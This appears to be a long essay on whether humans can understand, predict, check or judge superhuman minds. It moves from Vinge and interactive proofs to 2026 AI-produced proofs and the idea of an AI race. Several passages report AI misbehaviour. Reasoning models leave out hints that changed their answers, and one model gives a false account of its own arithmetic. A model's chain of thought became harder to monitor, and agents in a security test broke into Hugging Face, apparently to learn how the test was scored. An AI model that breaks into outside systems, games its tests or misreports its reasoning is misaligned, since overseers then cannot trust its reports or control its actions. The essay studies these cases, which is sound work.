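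People can rule out some results without knowing anything about the goal. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, pointed out that even a superintelligence would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light. He also noted that in 1982 two groups of physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People may therefore have a good deal to learn about the limits on future technology, even if they can't describe the technology itself.

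Nielsen also objected to treating uncertainty as total ignorance. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton. Nielsen was less confident about forecasting social, political and economic institutions, and noted that people do this badly even in the world they know. That is a large concession, because most people care more about the future of institutions, such as whether they'll still have a vote, than about physical limits, such as whether anyone can clone a quantum state.

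### Checking without understanding

People can often check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. A child can check that 8,633 is 89 times 97 by multiplying. Some claims can't be checked so directly, but a sceptic can still test them by asking the right questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him they are different colours. He can hold them behind his back, swap them or not, then show them again and ask his friend whether he swapped them. If the friend keeps getting it right, the balls must differ in some way that the friend can see.

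Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if someone can pair up their dots so that the lines match too. Producing such a pairing proves that two graphs are the same, but proving directly that they differ would require ruling out every possible pairing, and two graphs with 20 dots each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

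In the interactive version, a weak checker questions a powerful prover who claims that the graphs differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles the labels on its dots and shows the prover the result. The prover has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs really differ, the prover can compare the shuffled copy with each original and will always be right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A cheat has one chance in two of surviving each round, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is

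(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The checker ends up almost certain that the graphs differ while having no idea how the prover tells them apart. The coin toss must stay secret, because a prover who knew how it landed could pass every round. (Ordinary software can distinguish most graphs of this size quickly, so nobody needs a superintelligence for this particular job.)

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which establishes which problems the method can handle. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a checker with limited time can question an untrusted prover of unlimited ability and become convinced of true answers but almost never of false ones. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One problem in PSPACE is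 whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A prover could therefore convince a mediocre Hex player that the win exists without teaching them how to achieve it.

Shamir built on a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. In its simplest form, the prover claims to know the total of a polynomial over far more inputs than the checker could add up. The prover sends a short polynomial in one of the variables, which is supposed to give the sum over all the others. The checker confirms that it agrees with the claimed total, then picks a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. That leaves a claim with one fewer variable. They repeat this until the checker can verify the remaining claim alone.

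A prover who starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial to make the figures agree. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If the checker chooses from a billion numbers, the wrong polynomial has at most one chance in 100 million of giving the right value. Otherwise the prover has a new false claim to defend, and so on until the checker reaches the last one and calculates the answer. (They work with remainders modulo a large prime, so that the numbers stay a manageable size.)

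This result means that a weaker mind does not always have to take a stronger one on trust. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited ability, which no real machine has, so a superintelligence might know that something is true and still be unable to answer the checker's questions. Someone also has to do the checker's arithmetic, or trust a computer to do it.

A more serious limit is that the question must be stated exactly. Whether the first player can force a win is exact enough to check in this way, but whether a constitution would be fair is not. People could write down a precise definition of fairness and ask for a proof that the constitution satisfies it. If the definition left out something important, a valid proof could still leave them living under an unfair constitution.

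Vinge nearly made this point in 1998. He recalled having suggested, possibly through a fictional character, that after the singularity people might attain any goal they could state, if they could measure success objectively. He then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals nobody could attain. For the goals that remained, people would still need to know which ones were worth stating.

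Five years earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had imagined a happier version, in which a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The outcome would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods." People could judge the result without understanding almost anything that produced it. But Vinge could call the gods benevolent only because he had assumed that they would grant safe wishes, and he left "safe" undefined, adding "whatever that means" after the word.

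Bostrom gave an example of the opposite problem in the 1998 discussion. Suppose people knew that superintelligences were going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. They could predict the result in the abstract but might have no idea what the pleasure would feel like or what arrangement of matter would produce the most of it. They could also disagree about whether such a universe was good, even if they accepted every prediction.

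### Goldfish, dogs and insects

The most familiar argument for the strong claim is an analogy with animals. On this view, humans stand to superhuman minds as a goldfish, a dog or a chimpanzee stands to us. The analogy is fairly persuasive about reasoning. A goldfish could never follow an argument about interest rates, and Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog suggests that extra thinking time wouldn't help. Animals can also misjudge what people do for them, such as taking them to the vet. But they predict some human behaviour quite well. A dog that hears its owner pick up the lead can expect a walk without having a theory of the owner's mind.

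In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney made this objection using insects. He granted that insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense and may not even be conscious. To make the analogy work, he proposed asking whether the model of the world built into their behaviour works when they meet people. Often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch them, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans (Finney et al.). Insects miss nearly everything about human life, but they get some of the parts that affect them right.

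Finney's argument seriously weakens the strong claim as it applies to predicting results, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Evolution produced the butterfly's rule over a very long time by killing butterflies that behaved otherwise, and the rule works only for dangers that resemble the old ones. It doesn't protect the butterfly from insecticide or from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Some insect populations have evolved resistance to insecticides, but that too took a great many deaths. People facing a superhuman mind might likewise have good rules for every danger except the new one that mattered.

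Hanson rejected the idea that every creature is baffled by anything much more intelligent than itself. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans, however, acquired general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express and calculate an enormous range of things, and restricted ones. He concluded that a mind with this generality should be able to understand the nature of higher minds in outline. He noted that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought, although nothing like them existed in nature.

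Individual people can handle only so much complexity, but Hanson thought that humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand and run systems that no single member could. Group understanding helps with practical tasks, but it helps less when one person has to make a decision that depends on grasping the whole. If a hundred experts each follow one part of an argument, none of them may be able to tell whether the parts fit together.

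The disagreement is about whether the line Hanson described is the last one. Damien Sullivan used an analogy with hardware. Two computers may differ enormously in speed and memory, but they differ only in degree, while any computer differs from a wristwatch in kind. He saw no reason to think that anything was to humans what a computer is to a wristwatch. He suspected that all undamaged people, and other sentient beings, could comprehend the same range of things, but added that he might never know if he was wrong.

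Nielsen noted that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth, and suggested that superintelligences might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use. Vinge liked this idea, and suggested that people might not even recognise such a creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. They could then predict its behaviour about as well as they predict the tides, without following its reasoning or knowing that it reasoned at all.

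### Cognitive closure and universal explanation

The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued for a second line, above human beings. In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property or theory. A rat may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey to something that people can grasp. Human minds also evolved, so it would be odd if they were the first that could grasp everything. A property is no less real or natural because some kind of mind is closed to it.

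McGinn thought that people probably cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They can observe their experiences through introspection and the brain through perception and instruments, but neither method reveals both. He doubted that reasoning could ever supply the link, because he thought that reasoning from what people perceive in the brain produces only more physical concepts. Many philosophers disagree, partly because people have often formed concepts that looked nothing like what they could observe, including many in quantum physics.

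Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument supports only some of the five failures. It implies that a superhuman mind might use concepts no human could acquire, so people could never follow its reasoning, even slowly. But they might still be able to predict or check the result. A rat can't understand electrical engineering, but it can learn which lever delivers food. People might also be unable to judge the results, if what made a superhuman world good or bad depended on something they couldn't conceive of, perhaps suffering in a very strange kind of mind.

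The physicist David Deutsch takes the other side in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his case is that computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can carry out any computation that another computer can, and a person with pencil and paper can follow its program step by step. If superhuman thinking is a computation, it differs from human thinking in speed and memory, both of which people can increase by using machines. He considers the belief that some things are beyond all human explanation no better than a belief in magic.

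History gives Deutsch some support. Human brains seem to have changed little genetically since the Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years ago, yet people have gone from making stone tools to landing robots on Mars. Nobody looking at a band of hunters would have guessed that they were capable of quantum mechanics. But it's hard to tell from this whether humans can understand everything, since any subjects they could never understand would leave no trace in the history of science.

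A person can also carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, a man who speaks no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and produces sensible replies without knowing what any of them mean. Searle meant to show that computers don't understand either. That conclusion is much more disputed, and the point here depends only on the man's lack of understanding.

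The amount of work behind a decision can also make it hard to understand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who looked at one position a second, without sleeping, would take more than six years to cover one second of its play. Deutsch would answer that nobody needs to, because a good explanation compresses a lot of detail into something a person can hold in mind. It often does, but not every correct decision is guaranteed to have a short explanation. The only explanation for a move may be that it came out best in a search of several billion positions.

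So universality is a fairly good argument against the claim that people could never follow a superhuman mind's reasoning in principle. It gives much less reason to think anyone will follow it in the time available. Nor does it make the mind's next action easier to predict, since two people may be equally capable of understanding chess while one of them plays it much better.

By 1998, Vinge had his own reason for taking Hanson's view more seriously. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might not be much deeper than a human being. It might base its decisions on the results of a vast number of simpler internal processes, so that the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily, but they might learn little by asking for its reasons, because it might not know them, just as a chess grandmaster can't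 always say why a move looked right.

### The receding horizon

Lorrey's objection, that the singularity always stays ahead of observers who keep improving, applies mainly to prediction. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, he argued that some people already find the internet superhumanly incomprehensible, while those who use it daily consider themselves ordinary. Each group uses itself as the standard for what is human. He added that anyone too many generations of software behind would fall out of touch, but that there would always be niches for people at every level. A reply headed *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* pointed out that the people in Lorrey's example differ in knowledge but share the basic traits of one species, while a superintelligence would be more like an alien form of life.

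The horizon recedes only if observers improve fast enough. Suppose that somebody can now foresee 20 years of change, and that the pace of change doubles every two years while people's ability to keep up with it doubles every ten. After ten years, the pace is 32 times as high and the ability only twice as high, so foresight extends 20 × 2/32 years, or 15 months. With the two rates reversed, the same person would see further ahead every year. Lorrey simply assumed that ability would keep pace. Sullivan made a better case for part of this, observing that the people at the cutting edge are advancing too, and that it would be strange if those causing the change couldn't follow it as it happened. This argument is weaker if machines are causing the change.

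Vinge had replied that the change would be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He thought the human mind had been flexible enough to handle earlier technological horizons but doubted that it could handle this one, though augmented participants might adapt easily. As an argument for the strong claim, this is rather circular, because it assumes a change too large for unimproved people to follow, and Hanson and Sullivan disputed whether any change could be that large.

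Vinge's other, more interesting reply is that "horizon" implies the same person on both sides of it. He imagined distributed computer systems in which processes start, stop and combine as needed, and in which some processes have at least the power of a human mind. He found it hard to describe that as "us" moving along to better things. In Lorrey's argument, an observer's view keeps improving, but the observer at the end might not be the same one who started.

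This matters little for prediction or checking, because a forecast or a proof is equally good whoever produces it, but it matters much more for judging whether the result is good. Suppose a woman asks whether she should want a superhuman world, and the only version of her who could understand it well enough to answer is a greatly enhanced one, who says yes. The woman has learned that something which grew out of her approves, but the enhancement that allowed it to understand that world may also have changed what it cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have accepted recommend it, but they are judging it as vampires.

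## How far human understanding keeps up with AI systems in 2026

As far as anyone can tell, nobody in 2026 has met a mind wholly beyond human understanding, but mathematicians have had a limited experience of what that might be like. Between September and November, AI systems produced proofs faster than people could read them. Mathematics is a good place to look for failures of understanding because mathematicians can sometimes establish that an answer is right without having any idea why, which makes it easier to say exactly what they don't understand.

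### What a Lean proof guarantees

Much of the confidence in these proofs comes from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A statement in Lean works like a specification, and a proof is a piece of code that meets it. A small program called the kernel accepts a step in the proof only if it follows from the axioms or from steps already accepted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. An AI model may produce thousands of flawed arguments before one passes, but these do no harm because they fail the check.

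Lean's kernel can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when 3 and 5 are natural numbers. A careless translation of a claim about differences might therefore be much easier to prove than the original claim.

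For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing others that a result was true also meant explaining why. Lean, a program that checks proofs, separates the two, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. A mathematician with a valid Lean proof of the right statement can be almost certain of the result, but the code may give her little idea which steps matter or whether any would help with another problem.

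### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, this function equals

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all have a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the usual estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most about √x, ignoring constants and logarithms. For x = 10²⁴ that comes to about 10¹², which is tiny compared with the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes in that range.

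On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code that he said proved the Riemann Hypothesis. In a joint statement the next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, expressed "full confidence" that he was right (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). So experts had already checked the proof when Alexandr Wang wrote about an alien mind on 22 November, although Giella and other reporters were still calling the proof unverified.

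The checkers confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where specialists had examined it long before. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof-checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof (assuming that set theory is sound). The checkers ran these last tests on an inert copy, in case the original contained malicious code. They could therefore believe the result without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

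Even Alpöge had trouble following the reasoning. He had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied several key steps. He admitted in a footnote that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author didn't fully understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

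The proof's size made the problem look worse than it was. Alpöge's note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions of the code. The more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the more compact one has 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*.

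At ten lines a minute, a person working full time would need about 14 years to read the original and a little over three weeks to read the compact version. So most of the text that was too long for anyone to read on 20 November was padding, which was removed within five days. Reading the compact version is still far from understanding it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing an account of the ideas with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

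Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified the proof on his own computer. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he expects mathematicians to spend years working out how to apply it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

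Specialists can read a rival proof of the same hypothesis but don't yet know whether it is right, whereas they know that Alpöge's is right but can't yet explain it. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the rival proof for almost 12 years without AI. His supporters released the unfinished draft of about 900 pages hours after Alpöge's announcement. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps. But several people have since used AI to find possible problems in the argument, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

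### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. A major open question about them was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, the same kind of blow-up as in von Foerster's population formula. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution that it had also written out in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), published the next day.

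Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, anyone who worked through the paper in September was studying an argument that no computer had checked. Readers had wrongly assumed that Lean's check of the code also covered the paper.

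ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by late November many people considered the solution credible, though it still had no formal recognition. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route they were following. If he is right, at least two people already understood the main idea, and the case is poor evidence of machine reasoning that people can't follow. Some people accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, in a 79-page paper. They had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

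OpenAI then released far more mathematics than anyone could digest. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the claims in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

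Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check those by following the reasoning, and the writing makes this harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was kinder about the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better.

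The results also depend on one another. One 62-page manuscript claims to settle a famous question by proving that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A specialist might therefore follow the whole manuscript and still not know whether to believe its conclusion.

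People could still do some useful checking of proofs they didn't understand. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, adding that he hadn't understood any of them.

Mathematicians came to understand one of the October results fairly quickly. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. For primes up to 10²⁴, this limits the error in estimating their number to roughly 10²¹, a billion times the error that the full hypothesis allows. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes only nine lines of Lean, so there is little room for a mistranslation. By late November mathematicians had analysed the argument and found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered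 mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that it used things people had toyed with but had never managed to put together. He thought Alpöge and Claude's proof looked quite different at first glance, though he had first seen it only a few days earlier.

Secrecy is another obstacle. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't understand or check the proof because OpenAI hasn't let them see it, so their inability to do so isn't evidence of a limit on human understanding.

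### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Mathematicians learn from a machine's proof by working through it. Chess players had a harder time learning from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that trained by playing against itself, because it chose good moves without explaining them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of the program's chess knowledge and teach it to people.

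The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and tested whether it was new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fit AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in positions it hadn't seen.

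Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn something from a far stronger player that no human teacher could have shown them. But there were only four players, each solved only a dozen or so puzzles per stage, and the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle. There was also no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The filter for teachability also removed the concepts that the weaker program couldn't learn, and these may well have included any ideas too strange for people to understand. The experiment can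 therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much.

### Reading a model's reasoning and reconstructing what it did

Most of what AI systems do doesn't come with a proof that can be checked in Lean, or even a clear result like that of a chess game. People who want to know why a model gave an answer often read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. A reader could therefore understand every sentence of a chain of thought and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

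Both models are old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to read. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of its internal activity estimated the sum while another determined that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Tracing the calculation helped people understand it better than the model's explanation could have. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and most decisions that worry people are more complicated than addition.

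In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July security test at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents in the test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Just reading them, at a minute each, would take one person about 29 working weeks.

METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This shows that people can sometimes explain afterwards what they failed to predict. Still, METR was right to say "seemed", because messages between agents, like a chain of thought, are evidence about motive but may leave out what actually caused an agent to act.

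METR has a separate problem with measurement. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR says that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. People can understand tasks that take a week, but somebody has to design enough of them and find out how long people need for them. With more time and money, METR could presumably build a set that measures longer time horizons, unless models improve beyond the range of that set too.

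### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge's 1993 essay listed symptoms to expect as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. He also thought the event that set off the singularity might surprise the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters."

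The first symptom is visible in mathematics. In 1993, Vinge's examples of automation included software that spared people the drudgery of algebra. Claude has now supplied key steps in a proof of the field's most famous conjecture. People still do important work there. Alpöge chose the approach, and Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Mathematics may also be unusually easy to automate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

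Vinge's second symptom, that ideas spread faster, fits less well. Results did spread quickly in the autumn of 2026, and other researchers were building on the October zeta-function result within days of its release. But the ideas behind the Riemann proof have hardly spread, because almost nobody understands them yet. News that the hypothesis is true spread worldwide in a weekend, while the explanation was still an unfinished draft. Vinge was never very sure of this symptom, and admitted that ideas might only have seemed to catch on faster because he was getting older and losing his imagination.

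Surprise among researchers is easier to document. In August, Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that it described as an unintended by-product of Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to ETV Bharat, the company said at the time that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof three months later. Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker October result in his lifetime, called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

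All this is only weak evidence that the singularity is near. Vinge was describing researchers who accidentally set off runaway growth in intelligence, whereas Alpöge was surprised to get a result he had been trying for. Jobs and ideas were also changing in the way Vinge described long before 1993, without any superhuman mind. If AI were already driving its own development at an ever faster pace, Anthropic would be among the first to notice. Its models write most of its new code, yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

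### Falling behind

Nothing in this record shows that human understanding has failed in principle. The proofs couldn't easily have shown it, because a person with enough patience could check every step of a Lean proof. In that respect the machines resemble Vinge's weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster. A person could check all 76,000 lines of the compact Riemann proof and still miss the idea behind it, but ten days without finding that idea is poor evidence that nobody ever will. Mathematicians found familiar ideas in the October zeta-function proof, which is evidence that someone will.

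People are falling behind AI systems, sometimes by a lot. Each of the October results took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If one specialist needed a month to digest each manuscript, the whole release would take 60 years. In theory, a thousand specialists could share the work and finish within a month, but many of the papers are so specialised that only a few people in the world can read them. Those people would also have to stop doing everything else, and they would catch up only if the machines stopped producing proofs.

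The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that his field should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for what he calls proof digestion. This includes writing a result up, refereeing it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people can't understand shouldn't count as a proof. This is partly a dispute about what the word "proof" means. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they can now drop the assumption whether or not anyone understands why. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that this isn't what most mathematicians wanted from a proof.

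AI systems may help people understand such results, as they are already doing with Rubinstein's draft. But an explanation written by an AI could be easy to read and wrong, like the small model's explanation about carrying the one. Rubinstein can at least test his account against a proof that several computers have checked. A company director who asks an AI system why it recommended closing a factory will probably get a clear answer, but she will have nothing comparable to test it against.

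## What winning an AI race could mean

The companies whose AI systems produce work faster than people can follow say they are in a race, and their governments agree. A race needs a finish line, so that people can tell when someone has arrived. The competitors have to arrive in some order, and the first has to win most of the prize and be able to keep it.

The race to the South Pole met all these conditions. Roald Amundsen got there on 14 December 1911, 34 days before Robert Scott. Both parties could confirm their position with instruments, and nothing that happened later could change who had been first. National economies also compete, but no level of output ends the contest, so there is no GDP race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark in *Against racing to AGI*.

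### Electricity, cars and atomic bombs

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks most new technologies are more like the economy than like a race to the South Pole. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he asks who won the electricity race. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, and he got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much today. It is hard to say who won the computer race, since the candidates range from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates.

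Alexander accepts that the atomic bomb was a race, because a country either had one or didn't. He thinks AI is, in most circumstances, more like the stealth bomber. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals still had bombers that were only slightly less stealthy. Similarly, an AI company that is two years behind still has models, though they are worse.

His examples are a little too convenient, because electricity and cars spread mainly among countries that were already industrial. Industrialization itself greatly changed the balance of power. In 1841 the Nemesis, a British iron steamship, could go up Chinese rivers and destroy war junks that couldn't stop it. Steam engines eventually spread everywhere, but the countries that had them early dominated others for decades. Those countries were generations ahead, while AI companies are usually months apart.

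According to Alexander, people who think about superhuman machines still have two reasons for talking about a race. If a badly built AI could destroy humanity, it would be better for developers who know how to make one safe to build it before developers who don't care about safety. And if AI brings about a singularity, packing thousands of years of progress into a few, a country six months behind might find almost overnight that its rival has fusion power and starships. Alexander doubted that progress would be so sudden, since a lack of computing power often limits AI development. But he thought that only an event of this kind could turn a short lead into a gap nobody could close.

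AI therefore looks like a race partly because people expect a singularity. Without one, being six months behind mostly means using slightly worse software for six months. Alexander complains that many people call AI just another technology when somebody worries about safety, then call it a race that America must win when somebody suggests a delay. He is right that these claims fit together badly, although a person could consistently expect AI to resemble the steam engine, which brought no singularity but helped the countries that had it coerce others with gunboats.

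### A competition with no finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) object to the metaphor of an AI race. They argue that countries go on accumulating military AI with no fixed point at which they are done. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, but a Moon landing is easy to recognise and AI has no equivalent.

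They also think that a leader in AI tends to help its rivals advance. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with Claude, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

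Not every lead disappears so quickly. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few firms and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because such work takes huge factories and skills that nobody can download. This exception may be larger than they allow, because AI models run on those chips. A country that copies a model may still lack the hardware to run a million copies of it.

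They also doubt that AI that improves itself could give a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. Whether a follower catches up depends heavily on whether returns diminish. Suppose two countries each double their AI capability every three months and one is six months behind. The leader is two doublings ahead, so it stays four times as capable for as long as the doubling continues. If returns diminish instead, the follower closes most of the gap while the leader struggles to make further progress.

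Without such growth, Arbel and Tokson think a country could win a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its competitor. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. They ask policymakers who want this to say so openly. Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, grants that being first has clear advantages but denies that the winner takes everything.

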